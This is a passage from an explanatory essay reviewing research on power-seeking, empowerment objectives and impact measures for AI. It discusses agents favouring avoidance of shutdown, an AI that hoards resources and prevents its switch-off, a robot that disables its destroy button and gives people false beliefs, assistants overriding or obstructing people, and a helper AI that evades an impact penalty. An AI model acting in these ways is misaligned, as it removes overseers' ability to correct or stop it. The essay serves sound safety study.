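In Foster's approach, values come in through the preferences a person might have. If Jill has only one possible preference, her freedom depends on how good her best option is by that preference. If she has several, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another when it would serve her at least as well under all of them. To get a complete ranking, we can follow a suggestion by the economist Kenneth Arrow and give each possible preference a probability, then average how well each set would serve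 her. If every possible order of preference is equally likely, this can amount to counting options. For example, with ten careers in the world and no information about Jill, any set of three has a 30% chance of containing her favourite.

A simple count of options can be seen as an average over all possible preferences, including a preference for being poisoned over having lunch. Foster calls counting profoundly arbitrary when it ignores what people want. Leaving out absurd preferences makes the average more sensible, but someone has to decide which ones are absurd.

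Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar average to define an agent's power. Pick a reward function at random, and work out how much reward the agent could collect from its present position if it pursued that reward perfectly. The average over all the reward functions one might pick is its power. (The full definition leaves out the reward for the present position, which the agent gets whatever it does, and adjusts for how much it discounts the future.)

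Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to one room, and the right branch leads to a hall with three rooms. The agent must pick a room and stay there forever, and each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. On the left, the average reward is 0.5. In the hall, the agent can take the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so it has more power there. The right branch is also the best choice for three quarters of the possible reward functions, because each of the four rooms is equally likely to hold the highest reward.

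If the room on the left stands for being switched off, three quarters of the reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If the hall had 99 rooms, 99% of the reward functions would. Turner's theorems extend this reasoning to a broad class of environments and don't require rewards to be uniformly random. Under suitable symmetries, if one shuffles any reward function's rewards among the outcomes in every possible way, at least half of the resulting versions favour keeping the larger set of options. The result also extends beyond perfect optimisers to *retargetable* decision-makers, ones that a change of settings can direct towards different outcomes. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

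These results are about the share of possible goals. To conclude that a particular AI will probably seek power, we would also need to know how its training selects a goal, because training might reliably produce one of the goals that favour the room on the left. Turner infers from his theorems that a highly intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, but this inference depends on further assumptions about which goals such agents will have. The theorems also don't show that power is good, since an agent with a terrible goal benefits from options as much as any other agent.

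Turner thinks his measure is better than empowerment, and it does have the advantage that we can adjust it to ignore useless switches. Suppose one of the three rooms in the hall contains the ten switches, and we assign a separate random reward to each pattern. That room now has 1,024 states against 3 for the rest of the building, so about 99.7% of reward functions would send the agent there. We can avoid this by considering only reward functions that treat all the patterns alike. Empowerment can't be adjusted this way, except through the choice of sensors. But anyone who restricts the reward functions like this has decided that the switches don't matter.

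### Would an uncertain AI keep our options open?

In 2026, a forum writer argued that an advanced AI would preserve options without being taught to value them. An AI that expects to exist for a long time can't know which resources, abilities or conditions it will need, and may even change its own goals, so it should avoid closing off possible futures. Humans, ecosystems and other AIs produce new things that it could not produce alone, so destroying or controlling them would reduce what is possible. On this view, the AI would leave people alone out of prudence, without being told what is good. The writer admits that this protection would last only while people kept generating new possibilities, and that nobody knows how to measure the space of possible futures.

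Turner's theorems support part of this. An agent that doesn't know which room holds the reward has a reason to go to the hall and find out. But uncertainty isn't always enough reason to wait. Suppose an AI can carry out an irreversible plan now, which is worth 10 if the AI is right about the facts and nothing if it is wrong. Or it can check the facts first, which guarantees the 10 but loses 2, so waiting is worth 8. If the AI is 60% confident, acting now is worth 6 and it should wait, but at 90% confidence acting now is worth 9 and it should go ahead.

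The possibility that its goals will change also gives an AI little reason to keep resources in reserve. An AI that wants paperclips may be unsure how to make them, but if it came to want something else, it would make fewer. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it has more reason to prevent the change than to save resources for it.

The more serious gap is between the AI's options and everyone else's. Basteck and Lojkine distinguish a person's freedom, which is her influence over outcomes that matter to her, from her power over others, which is her influence over outcomes that matter to them. The argument from uncertainty gives an AI a reason to want both. Suppose a region produces 100 megawatts of electricity and a town uses 40 of them. If the AI takes all 100 megawatts, it has more options under almost any goal, and the people in the town have fewer. Turner likewise concludes that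 AIs with misspecified goals would compete with people for resources because resources are limited.

Salge and colleagues report work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that each maximise their own empowerment in a shared world. In some settings one agent could gain only at another's expense, while in others all of them ended up with high empowerment. So an AI that maximises its own options won't necessarily protect ours.

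If people are a source of novelty that an AI can't replace, the AI has a reason to keep the option of having people around. That doesn't require it to keep people's own options open. A seed bank preserves the option of growing a rare plant even if none are left in the wild. An AI could similarly store human genomes and records in case they became useful, or keep a few thousand people and use the rest of the land for something else. Even if it left everyone alive, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off or building a rival AI, because either would reduce its own options.

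## What happens when an AI is built to increase people's options?

An AI that maximises its own options may leave people with few. Some researchers have therefore proposed building AI that instead maximises the options of the people it serves.

### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, argued in 2022 that the goal of increasing people's options is most of what a safe AI needs. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* starts from the observation that people with very different long-term goals need much the same things first. A woman who wants to build a cathedral and a woman who wants to end malaria would both benefit from staying healthy, learning, earning money and making allies. An AI could help them do these things without knowing which of them had which goal.

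Cannell claims that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for almost any goal becomes the same as the best plan for empowerment. The discount factor measures patience as the value someone places on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit this year. Suppose a meal is worth 10 to someone today, and saving the money would buy her something worth 15 in twenty years. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later benefit is worth about 5.4 to her now, so she should buy the meal. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 12.3, so she should save.

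Cannell adds that an AI which empowers others should be about as easy to build as one that seeks power for itself. Any advanced AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and other agents. A selfish AI would find itself in each future it predicts and estimate its own empowerment, while an altruistic one would run the same estimate for somebody else. If the calculation were infeasible, selfish AIs couldn't do it either. He admits that both AIs would begin by gathering resources and improving themselves, so people couldn't easily tell them apart by what they did or said.

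Cannell also thinks the convergence protects empowerment from Goodhart's law, since optimizing a proxy does no harm if the best plan for the proxy is also the best plan for the target. But this argument requires a stronger convergence than anyone has proved, because Turner's theorems allow for many goals that don't favour keeping options open. The plans also match only in their early stages. The cathedral builder and the malaria campaigner both want money, but for different purposes, and an AI that only ever helped them earn it would not get the cathedral built or malaria cured.

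### Fun, and money that nobody spends

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety and the brain, replied that people want fun and want to avoid suffering as ends in themselves. If so, an AI that maximised their options would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. Cannell had already argued that fun, curiosity and the desire for status come from empowerment, because evolution favoured animals with more control over their future.

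In a response titled *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) accepts part of this history. Fear of heights tends to preserve a person's options, because falling off a cliff would end those options. But a baby can't work out which actions will give her the most options in later life. Byrnes thinks evolution instead gave people cruder drives that together approximate a drive for empowerment, and such approximations tend to fail in new environments. He adds that a reputation for quick revenge may protect people, but that they don't get angry in order to protect their options.

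Cannell answers that babies do learn from a general signal that rewards control. On his account, the signal doesn't distinguish between the position of a baby's own arm and a belief in her mother's head, since both affect what happens to her, so she learns to influence both. He and Byrnes didn't settle the matter, but Byrnes's objection holds whichever of them is right. For example, a man who learned to love singing because it won him friends may still want to sing when nobody can hear him.

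Another objection, which Byrnes credits to Charlie Steiner, is that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Someone with £1,000 could buy a piano or a holiday, but once she buys the piano she can no longer afford the holiday. A commenter on Cannell's post gives examples of people giving up options on purpose, such as a tourist who boards a submarine and a protester who has herself tied to a tree. Both have chosen to commit themselves, and an AI that kept their options open would prevent them from doing so.

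Cannell replies that spending often converts one kind of empowerment into another. The tourist comes home with new knowledge and a good story to tell her friends. But he grants that an expensive meal eaten at home alone does trade future options for present pleasure, and that an AI that pursued only empowerment would always refuse it, which is why his title includes "(almost)". He suggests that the AI could either discount the future as steeply as people do, or learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term.

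The remedies may help, but the same commenter doubts that anyone can find the right boundary between short and long term. An AI that looks only a little way ahead will miss much of what matters, while one that looks too far ahead will never let its user spend anything. An AI that learns people's short-term values also still needs a value criterion, though perhaps a simpler one than a full account of what they want.

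Byrnes also worries that the AI might change what people want. Suppose it makes a woman hungrier for power, and she then acquires resources faster. Her empowerment has gone up, but most people would call this brainwashing. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than she is would do better to earn the money for her. That removes the motive to make her hungrier for power, but the AI still has a motive to make her stop wanting to spend, because she keeps more options if she saves the money, whoever earned it.

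The most serious disagreement is about death. A commenter imagined that after five hundred years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she might decide she had lived long enough. Cannell thinks any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, because suffering causes suicidal thinking and nearly everyone would rather end the suffering than die. That is a good reply about people in despair, but the commenter had described someone at the end of a full life. Death would reduce her empowerment to zero, but that doesn't settle whether the AI should respect her decision, which is a question about values.

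### Copilots and door-openers

Early experiments produced some of the behaviour that these critics feared. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a copilot to help people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft safely. The copilot's reward combined the game's score with an estimate of the pilot's empowerment. With a suitable balance between the two, the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

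Cannell attributes the problem to the game being too short. If the fuel could run out and the pilot had years of life ahead of her, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering until the tanks were empty. This is probably right, but it also means an assistant with the wrong planning horizon could do the opposite of what its user wants.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021. They rewarded an assistant for the number of places that another agent, the leader, could reach. In a small grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader and, if it planned far enough ahead, stepped out of the way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with a large reward at the end, because the tunnel had few places to go. In a game of tag, however, assistants with this objective protected the leader better than directly supervised ones.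 In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to estimate by training a neural network to match actions with the futures that follow them. These projects mostly used grid worlds and simple games.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. These assistants often suggest a large block of code based on a wrong guess, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write only the code that the programmer would obviously have written anyway. It prepares each training example as follows.

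1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each next piece of the real program is, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and keep going for as long as the product stays above a threshold of 2^(−η), where η is a number the designer picks.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch of text and then stop.

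Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.24. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The rule relates to empowerment because predictable text gives its writer little influence. If anyone could have guessed a programmer's next line, it carries little information about how the program will turn out. Once the assistant has written it, she reaches a point where her next choice can make a difference. But the unpredictability of a choice only sets an upper limit on how much difference it makes. Whether she calls a variable "total" or "amount" may be hard to guess yet have no effect on what the program does. The rule would still make the assistant stop and wait for her, much as plain empowerment fully counts switches that aren't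 connected to anything.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with the language model Gemma-3-27B-it playing the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and then write up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), for at most 50 turns. They used 554 competition problems and compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to continue programs for a fixed or random length. The simulated programmer solved more problems with Empower than with any other assistant. On average, it solved nearly three times as many (192% more) as with one of the fixed- or random-length assistants. Empower also scored best on a measure that penalized solutions for the amount of text the programmer had to read and write.

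A possible weakness of this test is that the assistant learned from the same model it later helped. Ellis and colleagues designed the method for human-written programs, but here Gemma wrote the 4,138 solutions in the training set. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the trained rival assistants learned from the same solutions, and Empower still led in the number of problems solved when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer.

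The researchers then asked 18 people to work on a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One was trained with Empower at η = 4, a much looser setting that lets the running product fall to 1 in 16. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

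Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. If people had no preference, the probability of this result would be about 1.5%. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance.

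The Empower assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, about 208 per person with an average length of 44 characters, compared with about 333 averaging 82 characters for the other assistant. So part of its appeal may be that people like short, infrequent suggestions, regardless of how the assistant decides when to make them. The simulated test is better evidence that stopping at the right place helps, because it included assistants trained to be brief.

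Empower is *goal-agnostic*, meaning that it helps people without knowing or inferring what they are trying to do. It still depends on people, because it uses a language model trained on human code to identify obvious continuations, and the experiments used participants' preferences to judge which assistant was better. The assistant only imitates selected text, so it never searches for ways to raise anyone's empowerment. The experiments therefore support option-based assistance as a way to design a tool, but provide little evidence about a capable AI that maximises people's options.

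### Helping one person at another's expense

When a programmer works alone, there is nobody else for an assistant to hinder. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an assistant serves one person in a space shared with someone else. They generated five-by-five grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. In each world, a user and a bystander walked towards their own goals and got new ones when they arrived. The assistant could move boxes but took only the user into account.

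The researchers estimated empowerment by how much a person's next move affected where she would be three steps later. They counted a bystander as disempowered if her empowerment over time was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help her reach her goal, and tested both kinds in 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

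| What the assistant could do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims gave similar results for the less capable assistants, and the differences could be chance. For the more capable ones, aiming at the user's empowerment was much better for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing her for three steps at a time. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to freeze her.

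The assistants obstructed the bystander in several ways, although nobody had told them to. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left her there because freeing her did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. She was no worse off than she would have been with an assistant that did nothing.

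As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a further set of 110 layouts, in which the people had to collect a key before entering their goals. Of the 106 layouts where the one-sided assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. She also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

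Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about how much weight each person should get. Equal weights are not neutral either, because a plain sum ignores how power is distributed. If the user has 5 bits of empowerment and the bystander has 1, the total is 6 bits, the same as if each had 3.

### Heitzig and Potham's objective

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that distinguishes these cases and replaces empowerment with a measure of how many goals people can attain. The robot works from a list of goals that people might have, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants. Each goal is a set of possible states of the world, such as all the states in which a certain bridge is open.

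For each person and each goal on the list, the robot estimates C, the probability that she would attain the goal if she had it. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people and the robot itself will behave, and it shrinks if the goal would take a long time. Her individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and the exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

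A larger exponent ζ gives more weight to how reliable a person's options are, relative to how many she has. Suppose one person can choose between two goals and is certain to attain whichever she picks, while another can choose among four but has a 50% chance of attaining the one she picks. Ignoring delays and goals already met, with ζ = 2 the first person's power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit and the second's is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the second person's power is log₂(4 × ½) = 1 bit, the same as the first's.

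The robot then combines the power of different people into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot objects to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 3 bits each give P = −log₂(⅛ + ⅛) = 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, P = −log₂(1/32 + ½) ≈ 0.91 bits. The robot therefore prefers the equal case by a wide margin. As long as one of them has only 1 bit, P will stay below 1 bit however powerful the other becomes.

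Finally, the robot combines the values of P over the whole future into a long-term score. It gives more weight to the near future and prefers steady, predictable levels of power. It tends to choose actions with higher scores but doesn't always pick the highest.

This does better than empowerment on several of the earlier problems. A copilot that always hovered would reduce the chance of landing to zero, which counts against it if landing is on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham also show that their robot wouldn't overwhelm people with choices. Suppose a woman choosing from a menu is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as each other option. With ζ = 2, a menu of 19 options is best for her and gives her about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she would pick the right one only about 17% of the time, and her power would fall to 1.5 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment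 in the original sense would always prefer the longer menu.

### Which axioms are ethical choices?

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, which makes it easier to see where values come in. Some of the axioms are only technical requirements. For example, a goal that a person has no chance of attaining adds nothing to her power. If her life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, her total power is the sum of her power in each, which is why the formula uses a logarithm. Someone could accept both axioms without any view about how people should live.

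The inequality aversion is an ethical choice. Under one axiom, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Under another, some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to someone equally powerful. Together with the other axioms, these determine the form of P. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who started at 1 bit can justify taking someone from 1 bit to 0, but raising two such people above 2 bits each could. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three such people would not be enough.

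Requiring ζ to be greater than 1 also involves a judgement. The requirement comes from an axiom that favours making a likely goal likelier at the expense of an unlikely one. Suppose a patient has an even chance of regaining her sight and, separately, an even chance of regaining her hearing. These are the only two goals on the list. With ζ = 2 she has log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot could make her sight certain and her hearing impossible, she would have 0 bits, so the robot would count this as an improvement, though a patient who is a musician might not.

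Heitzig and Potham are open about all this. They call the exponents and discount factors "normative parameters", and explain that they want strong inequality aversion because human disempowerment is their main worry. They concede that some of the axioms may look extreme, and defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), lists the behaviour they want beside the part of the formula meant to produce it. For instance, they want the robot to make commitments, so they have it assume that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say this assumption is "not for realism".

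So the objective is goal-agnostic but still depends on value judgments, which means Heitzig and Potham's work can't show that structure alone identifies good outcomes. This isn't a criticism of them, since they never claim to have avoided ethics.

The list of goals raises the problem of the ten switches again. The axioms require that every possible state of the world belongs to at least one goal, and that all goals count equally. So the switches give someone 10 bits of power if each pattern is a separate goal, but none if all the patterns together count as one goal. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have, which would bring in human values by another route. They also warn that a badly chosen list could lead the robot into wishful thinking.

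A less visible problem is that P depends on the number of people. Under one axiom, adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone less powerful reduces it. With ξ = 1, two people at 3 bits each give a P of 2 bits, but three people at 3 bits each give only about 1.4. This does no harm while the population is fixed, but a robot that could influence how many children people have would need a further rule. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics are likely to arise.

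### How such a robot would behave

The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper, and its claims about behaviour rest on small mathematical examples and informal reasoning. One attractive prediction is that the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, a person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, she gets what she wants with a discounted probability of 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the added delay, so the robot would ask once and then do as she said.

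Other predicted behaviors are less desirable. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand.

An AI built to increase people's options would usually let them pause it but not destroy it. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with a robot's help and 90 without. If she is unlikely to pause it at any given step, and there is more than a negligible chance that she would destroy it, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because pausing it deprives her of its help only temporarily. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise human power by the robot's measure. But someone may want to destroy the robot because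 she thinks its measure is wrong, and then the measure is a poor guide to whether she should be able to.

Heitzig and Potham don't recommend maximising the score outright. They expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, which a robot could damage by maximising the score too aggressively. They also want independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

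## Can an AI's side effects be limited without saying which effects are bad?

Heitzig and Potham had to make several ethical choices before they could specify what their robot should increase. A more modest proposal is to give the AI an ordinary task and use a structural measure only to keep it from doing serious damage along the way. An *impact measure* is a penalty for how much the AI changes the world, which designers subtract from its reward for the task. With a good impact measure, someone could tell a robot to carry a box across a room without listing the vase, the cat and everything else it shouldn't harm.

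*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two tasks. A robot crossing a room might break a vase on the shortest path, though it could walk round it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette, while a penalty can save the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose crossing the room is worth 10 points by the short route and 9 by the long one, an omelette is worth 10, and the penalty for breaking a vase or some eggs is 3. The short route scores 7 after the penalty, so the robot takes the long one. The omelette also scores 7, but making no omelette scores 0, so the robot breaks the eggs.

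### Which states can the agent still reach?

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose is *relative reachability*. The agent calculates it as follows.

1. For every possible state of the world, it estimates how easily it could get there from the present state. This reachability is 1 for the state it is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. A state N steps away has a reachability of γ^N, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90.
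2. It makes the same estimates from a *baseline*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.
3. For each state, it works out how much reachability has fallen compared with the baseline, and counts any rise as zero.
4. It averages these losses over all the states. The designers choose how heavily this average counts against the task.

Suppose a room contains two vases. Ignoring the discount and the robot's position, there are four possible states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, or both broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. Breaking one vase makes two of these states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot could restore the baseline state. It would be 1 in either case,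 so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once she eats it, nobody can reach any state that contains the sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to preserve those states. Using inaction as the baseline removed this incentive, because she would have eaten the sushi anyway.

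But a baseline of complete inaction caused a different problem. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken at the end of a conveyor belt. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which made the world match the baseline again. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. They avoided it with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. After the rescue, the baseline includes an intact vase. To catch delayed damage, the agent also predicts what would happen if it did nothing from then on.

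In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was the right choice. Her example was an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the default includes the open door and any wind or burglars that come in, so the agent gets a penalty for closing it. She said she would prefer something closer to the original inaction baseline, and would specify in the task reward that a rescued vase should stay intact. She admitted that it is hard to specify every good consequence of a task such as inventing a cure for cancer.

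Krakovna also described a later method based on why side effects matter, which is that people will probably want other things done in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for future tasks it could still complete. To keep it from seizing the sushi, the reward covers only tasks that an idle agent could also have completed. She can prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when events are predictable, but unpredictable events are harder to handle. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should let that person eat it if they come and leave it intact if they don't. Comparing with an average of the two cases doesn't achieve this.

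All these methods need a definition of inaction. A grid world has an action for doing nothing, but a car whose driver does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent driving that car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to know that this is the sensible default.

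### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue each of these goals, compared with doing nothing. If Q_i is the agent's ability to achieve goal i, and there are n goals, the average form of the penalty is

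penalty = (1/n) Σ |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the agent does nothing, its ability to achieve the first is 0.8 and its ability to achieve the second is 0.2. A certain action would change these to 0.5 and 0.6. The first changes by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, so the average penalty is 0.35. If the task is worth 1 point and the designers give the penalty a weight of 2, the action nets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the agent takes it. With a weight of 3, it nets −0.05, and the agent does nothing. (The 2019 version adds the changes instead of averaging them and divides by the total ability under inaction, which gives 0.7 here.)

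Counting losses alone would reduce the penalty to 0.15, but Turner and colleagues have a good reason to penalise gains in ability too. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, its ability to achieve either goal falls to zero. If it disables the switch, it keeps abilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, while the AUP penalty is 0.5. AUP therefore discourages the agent from gaining power, which Turner's later theorems suggest would help it with many possible goals. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that AUP can also discourage desirable changes.

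The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one people really care about, and in the 2019 experiments they were random. Turner and colleagues expected this to work because many goals depend on the same things. For example, breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything there. They tested several agents in five small grid worlds, with these results:

| What the agent had to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
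|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Returning a rescued vase to the belt | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed | passed |

The AUP agent in the last column had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without one failed the off-switch test, because it compared only single steps and missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains. So the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using random goals instead of a list of states. Still, as few as five random goals prevented side effects, which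 supports the idea that different goals depend on the same things.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then ran a larger test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells. The researchers also recorded how much it disturbed green cells, which had no effect on its score. This time the agent had only one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed the agent's view of the grid into a single number.

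On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the AUP agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. On a task about removing red cells, the AUP agent avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. A cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting state did better on that task, but it usually left the agent with no reward when cells appeared at random. When the researchers made the AUP penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

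These experiments showed that a measure with no information about vases or green cells could protect them. But in the worlds the researchers chose, most of the bad effects reduced what an agent could do later. The results don't show how a penalty would deal with harm that doesn't affect the agent's abilities. The experiments also used much simpler agents than today's language models.

### Value-agnostic, safe and useful

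In 2018, Turner listed requirements for an impact measure that might restrain even a very powerful AI. It should work with any task, in any environment, and however the AI represents the world. The penalty should grow with the size and irreversibility of an effect. The measure shouldn't encourage offsetting or make the AI harder to correct, and it should be value-agnostic. Turner included this last requirement mainly because an impact measure is a backup in case an attempt to teach the AI human values fails, and a measure that relied on the same teaching might fail too. He also observed that anyone who could reliably measure good and bad impact would already have solved the harder problem, because they could build an AI to maximise good impact.

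Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it would be hard to make an impact measure that is value-agnostic, safe and useful at once. By "safe" he meant that the measure prevents every catastrophic plan, and by "useful" that the AI can still do things people want.

A penalty on side effects can easily be value-free and safe but useless. Suppose a task is worth at most 1 point and doing nothing is worth 0. A penalty of 2 on everything except inaction requires no information about values, and it stops the AI from causing any disaster by acting. But the AI will never act, because the best it could score is 1 − 2 = −1. Shah thought this absurd penalty met nearly all of Turner's requirements, since none of them required the AI to be able to do anything.

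His other example was AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Few people regard this as a disaster, but if humanity had valued its superiority at Go very highly, the same match would have been a catastrophe. A measure without information about values has to treat both cases the same way, so it either allows the catastrophe or blocks a harmless program.

Shah said that his argument was not a proof. The Go example shows that no value-agnostic measure could suit every set of values people might have had, but designers only need one that suits the values people do have. Turner replied along these lines that human goals are rarely of the form "never lose once". People who lose to a program can still switch it off and win later games, whereas real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals.

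Another commenter pointed out that people may have at least one goal of this form, which is never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. An AI could run such a simulation for an hour, delete it, and leave everyone's options as they were. Turner agreed that AUP does nothing to prevent suffering inside an AI's own computations, and called that a separate problem. I find this objection more serious than the one about Go, because it relies on a value that many people hold.

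Turner also argued that AUP takes some account of human values without learning them. People are more likely to switch off an AI that does things they hate, and an AI that is off can't achieve anything. Suppose an agent's abilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and an action would add a 30% chance of being switched off. The abilities would fall to 0.56 and 0.14, for an average penalty of 0.15. The agent needs only to predict what people will do to it, so the measure can still be computed without a statement of values.

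Shah welcomed this effect but thought it captured only part of what people want. The AI might let an approaching asteroid hit, even if it knew everyone wanted it stopped, because stopping it would have too large an effect. The protection also depends on people finding out about the harm while they can still reach the switch. Shah noted that the more a measure depends on approval to be safe, the less value-agnostic it is.

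As with any other proxy, a capable AI might find a way round the penalty. One commenter imagined an AI that releases a helper whose only job is to keep the measured impact at zero while it takes over unused resources. Turner answered that releasing such a helper would itself change what an agent could achieve, which AUP would penalise. The commenter replied that the helper could return resources, or assist whoever it had hindered, until the changes cancelled out. They didn't settle the matter.

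By 2020, Turner had added a note to his list saying he no longer endorsed judging impact measures this way. His later posts connected impact with power and opportunity cost, and he included AUP in his 2022 work on avoiding power-seeking. Avoiding power-seeking is a narrower purpose than preventing every bad effect, and AUP seems better suited to it because Turner's measure of power, like AUP, uses randomly chosen goals.

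### Letting some values in

Krakovna came to agree with much of Shah's argument. In the AXRP interview, she said it was "probably not possible" to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but its owner may mind a great deal if it was some special kind. To tell these accidents apart, the robot needs to know something about what people want from the bucket.

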